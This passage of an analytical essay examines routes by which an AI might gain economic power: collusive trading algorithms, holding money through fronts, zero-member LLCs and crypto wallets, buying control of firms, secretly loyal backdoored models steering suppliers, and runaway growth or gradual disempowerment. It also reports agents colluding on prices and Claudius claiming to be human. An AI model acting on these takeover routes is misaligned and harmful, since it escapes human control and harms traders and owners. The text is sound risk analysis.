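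In noisier markets, the programs trade cautiously because they learn badly. Suppose an aggressive order makes either $50 or −$30 with equal chance, for an average of $10, while a cautious one always makes $8. If a program starts with the correct estimate of $10 and *α* is one half, a single loss lowers the estimate to −$10 (ignoring future profits). The program then stops placing aggressive orders, so it rarely gets the results that would correct the estimate. A gain would raise the estimate to $30, but the program would keep placing aggressive orders and later results would correct it, so bad luck has a more lasting effect than good luck. Every program becomes too cautious in this way, and they all profit as a result.

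Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Goldstein (2026) reports in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that the programs colluded when noise was low or high but not in between. In both cases, the market became less liquid and prices contained less information. In an earlier draft, Dou and colleagues report that programs that punish each other profit mainly from the investors who ignore news, while the badly trained ones profit mainly from noise traders.

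A superintelligence would probably not make the second mistake, because a more capable learner would keep testing whether aggressive trading is profitable. The first mechanism could still work with more capable AIs. Several highly capable AIs could also explicitly agree to collude, and that agreement would be easier to maintain than one learned from prices alone.

The financial writer Aaron Brown objects to calling any of this collusion. *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) argues that collusion requires a secret agreement, and that these programs have neither an agreement nor an intention. Whether this counts as collusion doesn't change how much other traders lose, but it matters in court because American antitrust law forbids agreements not to compete, not the mere failure to compete. *Algorithmic collusion* (Dorner, 2021) cites a practical reason for that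 rule: a judge can hardly order a company to set prices without considering how its rivals will react.

### Programs that plan ahead

The programs described so far react to past results. In follow-up work, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave their programs the ability to plan. The programs learned to manipulate prices together and to profit from people who buy because a price has been rising. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presents this work to general readers.

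Suppose good news raises a share's true value from $50 to $55. The planning programs buy together until the price passes $55, and investors who follow trends push it further, perhaps to $60. The programs then sell, and the price returns to $55. The people who bought on the way up pay for the programs' profits. The same method works in reverse after bad news. Goldstein reports that the simpler programs that only react did not produce this pattern.

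This is harder to coordinate than ordinary collusion, for two reasons given in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026). Once the price is far above the true value, every trader wants to sell first, so the plan can collapse just before the traders profit from it. And if a trader sells early and no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing her. The programs overcame both problems with a more complicated version of the punishment rule, again without communicating.

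The scheme works only if trend-following is strong, the professional investors who would normally bet against an overpriced share have limited money, and the followers keep coming back. Real followers who kept losing might leave or change their rule, and a rival AI with enough capital could short the share as soon as it rose above $55.

### From simulated markets to real ones

Slow learning used to be a good reason to doubt that programs would collude in practice. In earlier simulations by Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020), two programs that set prices for competing products took about a million periods to learn to keep those prices high, which would be 114 years if each period were an hour.

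*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) shows that newer programs can learn much faster. Calvano's programs chose among 15 prices based on both firms' last prices, so each had to learn 3,375 (15 × 15 × 15) table entries separately. Frick used soft actor-critic, in which one neural network chooses a price and another estimates how well that price will do. A result at one price also changes the estimates for nearby prices, so the program needs less experience.

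Frick's programs could settle on high prices within 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly prices. According to the abstract, in 36% of simulations the programs' punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable, so the high prices were self-enforcing. (The introduction instead gives 36% as the share of tests of individual programs.) In the remaining cases, a price cut would typically have raised profit by only hundredths of a percent.

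Six years is a long time for two shops, but periods can be much shorter in a financial market. At one period per second, 50,000 periods would take about two trading days. This comparison makes learning look somewhat easier than it would be for trading programs, because Frick's firms face steady demand that they can learn precisely, with no noise and no new competitors. Traders have to learn from profits that depend heavily on luck.

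Simple simulations may also make collusion look easier than it is. Dorner argued that they leave out many of the problems that learning programs have in real markets, although this criticism predates much of the recent progress in AI. *By Fair Means or Foul* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2024) tested newer learning methods with three and five sellers, including cases where sellers could not see their rivals' prices. Prices still rose above the competitive level, but on average they were even higher than the benchmark for a single monopolist, so a high price in a simulation is not always a sign of skillful cooperation.

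Goldstein thinks that simulations of AI traders should predict real behavior better than laboratory experiments on people do, because a program does not detect whether it is in a laboratory. This is a fair point about simple learning programs, but the simulated market can still be unrealistic. All the speculators in the collusion experiments used the same algorithm with the same settings, which Dou and colleagues say helps collusion but is not strictly necessary. They also suggest that traders would avoid better algorithms for fear of starting a contest that ends everyone's profits. Trading firms have not usually shown such restraint. For example, they raced each other to get faster connections.

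Frick cites some evidence from real businesses, a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2023). Profit margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors all adopted pricing programs, but did not change much when only one station did. The increase took a couple of years, which suggests that the programs, or the people using them, learned gradually. Petrol stations post their prices in public and have the same few neighbors, so they can monitor each other much more easily than anonymous traders can.

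### Does manipulation lead to control?

Colluding AIs could at best make as much in total as a single superior trader would make alone. The earlier estimate of $150 billion a year, for perfect foresight about share prices, already assumed that no competitor reduced the profit. Several AIs could keep more of that sum by colluding than by competing, but they would have to share it.

Profits from manipulation could in principle exceed the limit, since manipulation creates new price errors to exploit, but the money still has to come from other traders. Individual traders in Indian share derivatives lost about $22 billion over the three years their regulator studied. Even if an AI could collect all of those losses and they continued at the same rate, it would need almost 140 years to make $1 trillion. It could operate in many countries at once, but traders would have more reason to leave each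 market as their losses grew.

A false price usually disappears once people learn the truth, but a buyer can keep what it bought at that price. Suppose an AI pushes down the share price of a $10 billion company by 20% and buys a tenth of it. It pays $800 million instead of $1 billion and still owns the shares after the price recovers. The manipulation saves it $200 million, but it still has to get the $800 million some other way. Its own buying would also push the price back up, so the saving would probably be smaller.

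Cornering an asset that people could not do without might give the owner power as well as money. Silver users could wait, melt down cutlery or switch to another material. But a company that had cornered advanced computer chips could decide which of its rivals received them, at least until someone else built more factories or a government intervened. This power over the economy would come from possessing the chips, not from their price.

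An AI that wanted to cause disruption would face fewer limits than one that wanted profit, because it would not need anyone to take the other side of a bet. The hackers who posted the 2013 tweet erased $136 billion of market value without having to trade. But prices rebounded within ten minutes, and the hackers gained no assets from the disruption.

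## Turning money into ownership and control of firms

An AI that made $10 billion by trading could not legally own any of it. No country treats an AI system as a legal person, so it can't open a bank account, sign a contract or sue in its own name. It would need a person or a company to hold the money for it, or it could use a cryptocurrency wallet, which in practice belongs to whoever knows the secret key that authorizes payments.

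### Who can hold the money

American banks must ask anyone who opens an account for a name, address, date of birth and identification number. When the customer is a company, the bank must generally identify every person who owns at least 25% of it, plus one person who manages it. European rules use a similar threshold. Five people who each held 20% for an AI would all fall below the threshold, but the bank would still have to identify a manager.

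Government registers add little information about who owns companies in the United States. A 2021 law would have made most companies report their beneficial owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in America.

A human who fronts for an AI legally owns the money and could keep it, and the AI could not sue him. It would have to pay him enough to stay loyal, or threaten him. Someone who holds $10 billion for a salary of $200,000 has an obvious reason to look for a way out of the arrangement.

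In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019), the law professor Shawn Bayern argues that a program could control a company with no human owners. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible type of American business whose owners are called members. A founder sets up an LLC as its only member. She adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, which says the company will do whatever a certain program decides. She transfers the program and its hardware to the company, then resigns. The company now has no members, and the program can enter contracts and buy property on its behalf.

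Another lawyer, Matthew Scherer, objects that courts would not let an LLC continue after its last member left, partly because New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that a definition does not override a statute's operative provisions, and that New York law lets an LLC survive for a time without members. An LLC can also lose all its members by accident. AI-law scholars writing in Technical.ly give the example of a company whose partners have all died.

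Bayern also describes two versions that avoid the dispute. In the first, the founder sets up two LLCs, makes each the only member of the other, and then withdraws from both. In the second, the company has 1,000 members scattered around the country, and 990 of them must agree before anyone can overrule the program. Twenty of them take a small payment to vote against everything. Only one state would have to accept such a company, because other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the state that formed it.

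Bayern's reading of the statutes seems plausible, though courts have had few chances to test it. But it concerns company law, and banks follow separate rules, under which a company with no members still has to name a human manager to open an account. If sued, the company would also need a lawyer, or it would lose by default. Bayern accepts that legislatures could close the gap, and the law professor Lynn LoPucki thinks they should, writing that the survival of the human race may depend on rejecting Bayern's premises.

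Delaware is the legal home of more than 2 million companies. Its secretary of state has said that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC there now because the process involves too many human steps, according to Government Technology. But a draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would let an AI agent manage a new kind of company, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), for a trial period of up to two years.

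The AIC would still have an owner. One person or one Delaware business would have to be its only member, keep a minimum amount of cash in it and be able to shut the agent down. The state could order the company to dissolve, without court review. The draft also presumes that an agent intended whatever a prudent person would have foreseen, which matters because fraud normally requires intent. But the member could itself be an LLC, and somebody would then have to find out who controls that LLC.

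Spotlight Delaware reports that legislators will not consider the bill before 2027. Its supporters say that AI agents already do business and that nobody is clearly accountable when they cause harm. The corporate lawyer John Jenkins is unconvinced, and asks in *Delaware Contemplates an "Artificial Intelligence Company"* (Jenkins, 2026) why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, from liability.

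### Truth Terminal's fortune

The closest thing so far to a rich AI is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts jokes and manifestos on X. The New Zealand performance artist Andy Ayrey built it in 2024 on Meta's Llama model. Walker (2025), in *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, reports that the investor Marc Andreessen gave the chatbot $50,000 in Bitcoin that summer. In October, an anonymous user told it about a new cryptocurrency based on one of its favorite jokes, and it endorsed the coin.

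People then sent Truth Terminal large amounts of the coin, hoping the chatbot would promote it. Within about a month, the coin's total supply was worth more than $1 billion on paper, though its value later settled near $80 million. Walker gives two figures for the chatbot's own holdings at their peak in 2025, about $50 million and more than $66 million. The chatbot probably could not have sold them for that much, because a large sale would have pushed the price down.

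Ayrey controlled the money. He said he managed the wallet and would hand it to a trust or similar body, according to ChainCatcher's *The personally held GOAT will not be sold for now*. He also approves every post. Before Truth Terminal endorsed the coin, he asked the model several times whether it wanted to, then published its answer. In early 2025 he set up a non-profit, the Truth Collective, to own the wallets until AIs can legally own property.

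An AI could hold a cryptocurrency key without telling anyone. Bayern (2014) pointed out in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* that Bitcoin lets software do business on its own account, with no bank and no human owner. The AI could rent computers from anyone who accepts cryptocurrency. It would normally need a broker to buy shares in a large company, and brokers, like banks, have to check identities. Some firms sell digital tokens that follow a share's price, but many carry no voting rights.

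### From shares to votes

A share usually comes with one vote. Shareholders elect the directors, and the directors choose the chief executive, so anyone with more than half the votes can eventually replace the management. Less is often enough, because many small shareholders don't vote. If only 60% of votes are cast, a shareholder with 31% of all votes wins. In Delaware, every director must be human, so even an AI that controlled all the votes would have to find people to sit on the board.

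An AI buying up a listed company would also have to disclose its stake well before it gained control. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed American company must publicly disclose the stake within five business days, along with who they are, where the money came from and what they plan to do. Britain's threshold is 3%. People who act together count as one buyer, so an AI that hid its stake by spreading its purchases over several fronts would be breaking the law, although regulators might take a while to notice.

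Larger purchases need permission. In the United States, a buyer of more than roughly $130 million of a company's voting shares generally has to notify the competition authorities and wait, usually for 30 days. Foreign buyers face a separate review. Nippon Steel agreed to buy U.S. Steel in December 2023 for about $14 billion, and President Biden blocked the sale. President Trump allowed it 18 months after the agreement, once the companies had given the government a "golden share" with a veto over some decisions.

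Directors can also resist. A poison pill lets every other shareholder buy new shares at a discount if one buyer's stake passes a set level, often 10% to 20%. Suppose a company has 100 shares and a hostile buyer owns 20. If the other shareholders buy one new share for each of the 80 they own, the total rises to 180 and the buyer's stake falls to 11%.

Some companies need no such defense because their founders hold shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta with roughly an eighth of the shares, so he could outvote an AI that bought every other share.

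These obstacles are more likely to delay a rich buyer than to stop one. Elon Musk revealed in April 2022 that he owned about 9% of Twitter. The board adopted a poison pill that would take effect if he acquired 15% without its approval, but ten days later it accepted his offer of $44 billion. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later accused Musk of disclosing his stake 11 days late, which it said had saved him at least $150 million. But Musk was well known, with a track record and lenders who knew him, and the board would have examined an unknown buyer with the same money more closely.

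### Who already controls companies

A buyer can control a company for less than the price of a majority stake by owning it through other companies. Suppose company B is worth $10 billion, and company A owns 51% of B and nothing else. A is then worth $5.1 billion, so a buyer could control both companies by buying 51% of A for about $2.6 billion. Adding a third company that owns only 51% of A would cut the cost to about $1.3 billion.

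In *The network of global corporate control*, Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011) traced such chains around the world. They started with 43,060 multinational companies in a 2007 database and followed every ownership link, which produced a network of about 600,000 companies and shareholders. In their simplest model, a shareholder with more than half of a company has all the control. They then added up the revenue of all the companies each shareholder controlled, directly or through other companies.

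"The Network of Global Corporate Control" found that 737 holders had 80% of the control over the revenue of the multinationals it studied. A core of 147 companies, mostly banks and other financial firms, had nearly 40%. The largest holders had about ten times as much control as their wealth would suggest. Two other ways of estimating control gave similar results.

Control may therefore be much more concentrated than wealth, but this may not make it easier for an AI to buy. The companies in the core own about three quarters of one another's shares, so an outsider who bought all the rest would hold only a quarter and could lose every vote. Vitali and colleagues mention protection against takeovers as one reason companies own each other's shares.

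It is also unclear how much the concentration matters in practice. Vitali and colleagues had no evidence that the core had ever acted together. Lehman Brothers, one of the 50 largest holders on their list, went bankrupt the following year. Many financial firms hold shares for their clients and may have little interest in running the companies.

The same doubt applies to index funds, which buy every share in an index. *The Specter of the Giant Three* (Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst, 2019) estimates that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies. It argues that the three use this power too little because index funds charge very low fees. If a fund with a 0.05% fee raises the value of a $1 billion holding by 1%, its clients gain $10 million and its manager gets an extra $5,000 a year.

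The funds' votes can still decide a close contest. In 2021 a small hedge fund, Engine No. 1, won three of the twelve seats on ExxonMobil's board while owning about 0.02% of the company, because the three big managers supported some of its candidates. An AI could try the same thing, and would need good arguments and respectable candidates more than money. However, winning three of twelve seats would not give it control of the board.

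### The price of half the world's shares

If the world's listed shares are worth $150 trillion, a reasonable round figure for 2026, half of them would cost $75 trillion at current prices. Buyers of whole companies usually pay a premium of around 30% to persuade shareholders to sell, which would bring the total to $97.5 trillion.

The table compares this with the annual trading profits worked out earlier, which were $150 billion with perfect foresight about share prices and $13 billion with a 0.5% edge in every share.

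| Value of the target | Half, plus a 30% premium | Time at $150 billion a year | Time at $13 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All listed shares, $150 trillion | $97.5 trillion | 650 years | 7,500 years |
| One company, $500 billion | $325 billion | 2.2 years | 25 years |
| One company, $50 billion | $32.5 billion | 11 weeks | 2.5 years |
| One company, $6 billion | $3.9 billion | 9 days | 3.6 months |

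The first row overstates how long the AI would need because it leaves out dividends. If the AI received dividends of 2% a year on everything it owned and spent them on more shares, and if its trading profits grew in line with the market, it would need about 156 years instead of 650. Nobody could keep such a plan secret for that long, and many owners would refuse to sell at a 30% premium.

An AI could also buy companies with shares instead of cash. AOL paid for Time Warner with its own shares in a deal announced in 2000. AOL had about a fifth of Time Warner's revenue, but investors valued it so highly that its shareholders received 55% of the combined company. Investors might value a company run by a superintelligence just as highly, and its founders could keep control by holding shares with extra votes while paying for acquisitions with ordinary shares.

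This plan is better than saving up trading profits, and the sum in the table does not rule it out. But it depends on investors knowing about the AI and liking it, and every large purchase would still go through merger review.

### A few companies that others depend on

An AI might need to control only a few key companies, rather than half of the market. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. Whoever controlled either company could decide which customers to supply first. Some of their suppliers are much smaller, such as JSR, a Japanese maker of light-sensitive chemicals for chip factories, which was bought for about $6 billion in 2024. An AI with perfect foresight about share prices could earn that much in about two weeks.

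A fund backed by the Japanese government bought JSR because the government considered the company too important to leave to the market. Other important suppliers are not for sale. A foundation owns Zeiss, which makes the mirrors in ASML's machines, and a family owns most of Trumpf, which makes their lasers. A foundation friendly to ASML has the right to buy enough new shares to block a hostile bidder. Governments watch the industry closely, so an unknown bidder for any of these companies would attract more attention than one for a hotel chain.

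Even full ownership may not secure control. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government took the power to block decisions at Nexperia, a chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. An Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief executive and put a trustee in charge of nearly all its shares. China responded by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers in several countries soon ran short of inexpensive chips.

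Nexperia's case supports both sides of the argument. A fairly small company had power over much larger ones because they could not replace its products quickly. But its legal owner lost control within days, and the pressure on carmakers came from China's government, which could stop trucks at a border. An AI that owned Nexperia through shell companies would have had no government on its side unless it had first won one over.

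### Control without ownership

An AI may not have to buy control of a company, because managers may give it control by letting it set prices, choose suppliers and screen job applicants. The company already has bank accounts, contracts and a legal identity, so the AI would not need its own, and the shareholders and directors would stay the same.

In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management business said it would stop using outside advisers on how to vote its shares in American companies and would use its own AI platform to help instead. Morgan Stanley already gives AI agents access to its trading platforms, according to the head of Delaware's AI committee, quoted in Spotlight Delaware.

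If companies that together spend $10 trillion a year followed one AI's advice on suppliers, and the AI steered 1% of that spending toward a company it favored, that company would gain $100 billion a year in sales. The AI would not have to spend any money, and a 1% shift might be hard to tell from an ordinary difference of opinion about suppliers.

80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes how an AI's developers could deliberately make it secretly loyal to them and sell it throughout the economy. It cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained models to behave badly in response to a hidden trigger, and the behavior survived safety training. The experiment is decent evidence that a developer could hide a simple instruction in a model, but weaker evidence that a model could pursue a business strategy across thousands of companies for years without anybody noticing.

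Directors who have delegated decisions to an AI can legally take them back. Whether they can in practice depends on how many of their staff still know how to do the work and whether another AI could replace it. A company that uses AIs from three providers could compare their advice and drop one that kept recommending the same odd supplier. The comparison would be much less useful if every provider sold a version of the same model.

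Competition also pushes firms to delegate to AIs, as Kulveit and colleagues argued in their work on gradual disempowerment. This pressure depends on whether AIs can run a business better than people can, which several groups have started to test.

### AI-run businesses so far

The best-known tests come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses. In Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic had a version of Claude, called Claudius, run a vending machine in Anthropic's office. Claudius found suppliers, set prices and talked to customers. It also lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let Anthropic's staff talk it into steep discounts, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

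A second phase went better. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that nobody can tell which change helped, because Anthropic and Andon Labs introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and extra roles at once. But reporters at the Wall Street Journal persuaded a similar machine to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

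Andon Labs also has a simulated version, Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a vending business for a year and deals with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money in its account at the end. LLM Stats' *Vending-Bench 2* lists a score of $8,018 for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by the model's developer. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, roughly eight times as much, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. No person seems to have played the full year to check that estimate.

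In a later test, Andon Labs had three newer models run competing vending machines and email each other under false names. The models soon began to coordinate their prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Unlike the trading programs in the previous section, which learned to collude without any messages, these models could make an explicit agreement but had trouble keeping it.

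In the most ambitious test, Andon Labs had an AI agent called Luna run a real shop. The company signed a three-year lease in San Francisco in spring 2026, at $7,500 a month, and gave Luna $100,000 and a payment card. Luna, which also runs on Claude, chose the stock and hired the staff. After four months it had lost $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Rent accounts for $30,000 of that.

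Luna's main weakness as a manager was that it could not say no. It approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop unstaffed and forced it to close. It offered to send an employee money from a Venmo account it did not have, and it posted another employee's salary where colleagues could read it. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna eventually dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten the attendance policy it had written.

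Andon Labs put another agent, Mona, in charge of a café it opened in Stockholm. Fortune (2026) reports that Mona advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made the job offers without help. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) relays that Mona was less good at buying supplies, and ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When Mona suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, the staff explained that they would probably explode.

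It is hard to know how much of Luna's loss to blame on the AI. Many new shops lose money in their first months, and Andon Labs did not open a second shop under a human manager for comparison. The forgetfulness and eagerness to please are clearer faults, because they appeared in several of the tests, but they are faults of particular models that a superintelligence would presumably not share.

The agents had a good deal of authority in these businesses but no legal power. Andon Labs signed the San Francisco lease and provided the money, and its researchers read the messages Luna sent to the staff. Andon Labs also formally employs the shop workers and guarantees their pay, so that their livelihoods do not depend on Luna's judgment alone.

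## Outgrowing the human economy through production

AI agents such as Luna still lose money running a single shop. If AIs learned to run businesses well, they could bypass financial markets by undercutting human firms and reinvesting the proceeds until AI-run firms made most of what the world produces. The Omega Team's companies grow roughly this way late in Tegmark's story.

Trading profits come at other traders' expense, but someone who buys a cheaper battery is better off and has every reason to buy another.

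### How long it would take

Suppose AI-run firms produce 1% of the world's output and grow by 50% a year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3%. The ratio of AI output to other output then rises by a factor of 1.5/1.03, or about 1.46, every year. It starts at 1/99 and has to reach 1 before the AI firms produce half of everything, which takes

ln(99) ÷ ln(1.5/1.03) ≈ 12.2 years.

If the AI firms double their output every year, they need only 6.9 years. The table shows the slower case, with world output starting at 100.

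| Year | AI-run firms | Rest of the economy | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 4 | 5 | 111 | 4% |
| 8 | 26 | 125 | 17% |
| 12 | 130 | 141 | 48% |
| 16 | 657 | 159 | 81% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 179 | 95% |

The AI firms produce only about a sixth of output after eight years, but four fifths after 16. The rest of the economy never shrinks, and after 12 years it is 43% larger than at the start, so people could be richer than ever while their share of the economy collapsed.

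A single company can grow this fast. Amazon's revenue rose from $148 million in 1997 to $24.5 billion in 2009, an average of about 53% a year. But 1% of world output is more than $1 trillion a year, and sustaining such growth from that starting size is much harder.

The sum also measures output in money, so goods count for less as they get cheaper. If the AI firms made 50% more goods each year but their prices fell by 20% a year, their revenue would grow by only 20% a year, and they would need about 30 years to reach half.

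The AI firms would also need customers. In year 16 they produce about four times as much as everyone else combined, so people could not buy most of that output with money earned elsewhere. The buyers would have to be other AI firms or their owners.

### Power, chips and heat

A program can be copied for almost nothing, but adding machines to run the copies is much harder. Data centers used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. If their use doubled every year, it would equal the world's 2024 supply after about six years, which is before the faster-growing AI sector reaches half of output. More efficient chips and programs would delay this. But factories and robots need power too, and a steel furnace's efficiency can't be improved as much as a program's.

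Construction also takes time. A chip factory usually takes at least two years to build, and a nuclear power plant often takes a decade. A shortage of one part can hold up production, as it did for carmakers during the Nexperia dispute.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, estimates that physical capital, such as machines and buildings, could double about once a year after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do. Davidson has since said that capital might double faster if AI had first improved itself a great deal, and that doubling might take only weeks at the limits of technology.

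Even with very good technology, waste heat would eventually limit growth on Earth. At a hundred times today's energy use, the waste heat from fuel or fusion would warm the Earth about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that level in less than seven years. The economy could keep growing by using energy more efficiently or by moving into space, but these limits make 12 years look more plausible than seven.

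### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A sector of many competing firms could become most of the economy without giving anyone control of it. Forethought asks whether a single country could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone.

AGI would let a country turn output into more workers, who produce more output, so a larger economy might grow faster and keep extending its lead. The essay illustrates this with the formula

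*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting size, *t* is the time in years and *k* is a constant. At any moment the growth rate is *k* times the economy's current size. If *k* is 0.001, an economy of 60 starts out growing by 6% a year and an economy of 40 by 4%. After 10 years they have reached 150 and 67, and after 15 years 600 and 100, so the leader's share has risen from 60% to 86%. The formula gives the leader infinite output after 16.7 years, so it has to fail before then. How far ahead the leader gets depends on when that happens.

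Trade makes this harder, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. To outgrow everyone else, a country or alliance therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than that. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would reach about 73% of the total.

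The leader would also have to stop other countries from copying its technology, which Forethought considers the most serious objection. Followers can skip most of the research, which is partly how Japan and China caught up so quickly in the 20th century. Most of the world's factories and workers would also be outside the leading country. If American AIs showed German workers how to build robots in German factories, the robots would be in Germany. The American government could forbid companies from selling this help abroad, but that would hold back American companies and make Americans poorer for a while.

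A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects secrets to leak much less once AIs do the research, because no human employee would know anything worth stealing. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a head start of perhaps months and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. That may be right about research secrets, but buyers can still learn how a robot is designed by taking it apart.

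Members of the winning alliance also have reason to distrust each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer not to form the alliance. A single government has less to fear, since it can stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

Outgrowing the rest of the world would be harder for a company than for a country. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. Forethought imagines an AI company that already has $1 trillion of it and has nine months before a rival catches up. To overtake everyone else in that time, the company would have to double its capital every month. If doubling took a year, it would need about nine years and would have to keep its lead throughout. Even with perfect foresight about share prices, it would take nearly seven years to earn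 the first $1 trillion by trading.

A temporary lead might become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collected most of the rest could be far richer than everyone on the planet. But if other countries raced for those resources too, a country with 60% of the world's output might get only 60% of them, which would lock in its lead without increasing it.

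### A web of firms that nobody runs

Humans could also lose control of production without any country or company pulling ahead. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher and former algorithmic trader at Jane Street, describes how this could happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021).

Critch's story begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. It works so well that it can do most of their jobs, and firms that don't use it fall behind. Firms in mining, construction, property and utilities automate almost completely and begin to trade mainly with one another. Together with factories whose robots can build nearly anything, they form what he calls a production web, a group of companies that needs nothing from companies outside it.

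For a long time people benefit, because the web sells them goods at very low prices and gives laid-off workers generous payments. Directors grow unsure whether the companies still serve human interests but struggle to prove harm, because American antitrust law focuses mostly on whether consumers pay too much. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web for their basic needs and its facilities are well defended. It gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

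Critch tells the story in three versions. Firms automate management first in one and engineering first in another. In the third, the banks automate too and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the web's companies, and their economies boom, so stricter countries either follow or lose importance. The outcome is the same each time because competition keeps pushing toward it, whichever firm or government takes the next step. Critch compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and that friend rejoins them.

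The disaster in the story depends partly on competition, but also on AIs that do not want what their owners want and on owners who cannot tell. The companies' real objectives are large networks of numbers that nobody understands, left over from training that rewarded productive business. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could automate just as fully and trade in the same web, but its shareholders would not want it to use up the oxygen.

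### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues give the general argument behind stories like this one. It has six claims.

1. Markets, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them just by being needed for work.
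3. If AI does the work, both kinds of influence become weaker.
4. Institutions already reward some behavior that harms people, and AIs may be better at collecting those rewards.
5. Trouble spreads from one institution to another, because money buys political influence, which can then bring in more money.
6. If many institutions drift away from human interests together, people could lose almost all their influence, and eventually the means to survive.

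The second claim is the least obvious, because no large society has ever been able to function without its people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and workers have received about 60% of that output for more than a century. People therefore provide most of the demand and much of the supply. Governments also need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator depends on police officers who might refuse an order.

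The best available test is a country that gets its money from something other than its citizens' work. Governments that live mainly on oil revenue can often buy the support of the elite and the army while paying less attention to everyone else. But Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, is still one. Needing taxpayers seems to be one of several things that make a government responsive. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* strongly agrees with the overall argument but also doubts that taxes are so important, and puts more weight on people's ability to stop working or rebel.

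A government could tax AI firms and give the money to people who lost their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on the state for their income just when the state had stopped depending on them. They would have to trust the state more while having less power over it.

Culture could change in a similar way. An idea that ruins the people who hold it has usually died out with them, which limits the harm it can do. If AIs could preserve such an idea and pass it on to each other, it could spread even though it was bad for every person who heard it. This part of the argument is more speculative than the economic one, since AIs still learn mostly from what people write.

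### Do owners keep their power?

Many retired people earn no wages but still have pensions, savings and votes, and the same might be true of humanity as a whole. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls the economic argument "unconvincing as stated" because some people would still own capital and receive a large income from it, even if nobody earned wages. Highly capable AIs could also invest that income for them. In the earlier calculation, if the AI firms' owners received a fifth of what those firms produced in year 16, they would get more than the whole world produced at the start.

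The history of Europe's landed aristocracy suggests that such owners could still lose their position. Before the industrial revolution, landowners held most of the wealth and ran most governments. Industrialists who started with much less overtook them within a century or two, even though new factories and railways needed a great deal of capital, which should have favored the landowners.

Some landowners did adapt. The Grosvenor family, whose fields became some of London's most expensive streets, is still among the richest in Britain. But most of the growth came from new firms, and landowners who knew farming could not easily tell which factories would succeed. Many successful firms also funded their expansion from profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy in. Modern investors have a similar problem, because index funds hold companies already on the stock market and miss most new ones.

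The original owners' share of wealth shrinks faster when more of the new wealth goes to newcomers. Suppose the world's wealth keeps doubling, and each time newcomers get a fixed fraction *f* of the increase, while existing owners divide the rest in proportion to what they already have. Each doubling then multiplies the original owners' share by 1 − *f*/2.

| Newcomers' part of the new wealth | Original owners' share after 10 doublings | After 30 doublings |
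|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 86% |
| 20% | 35% | 4% |
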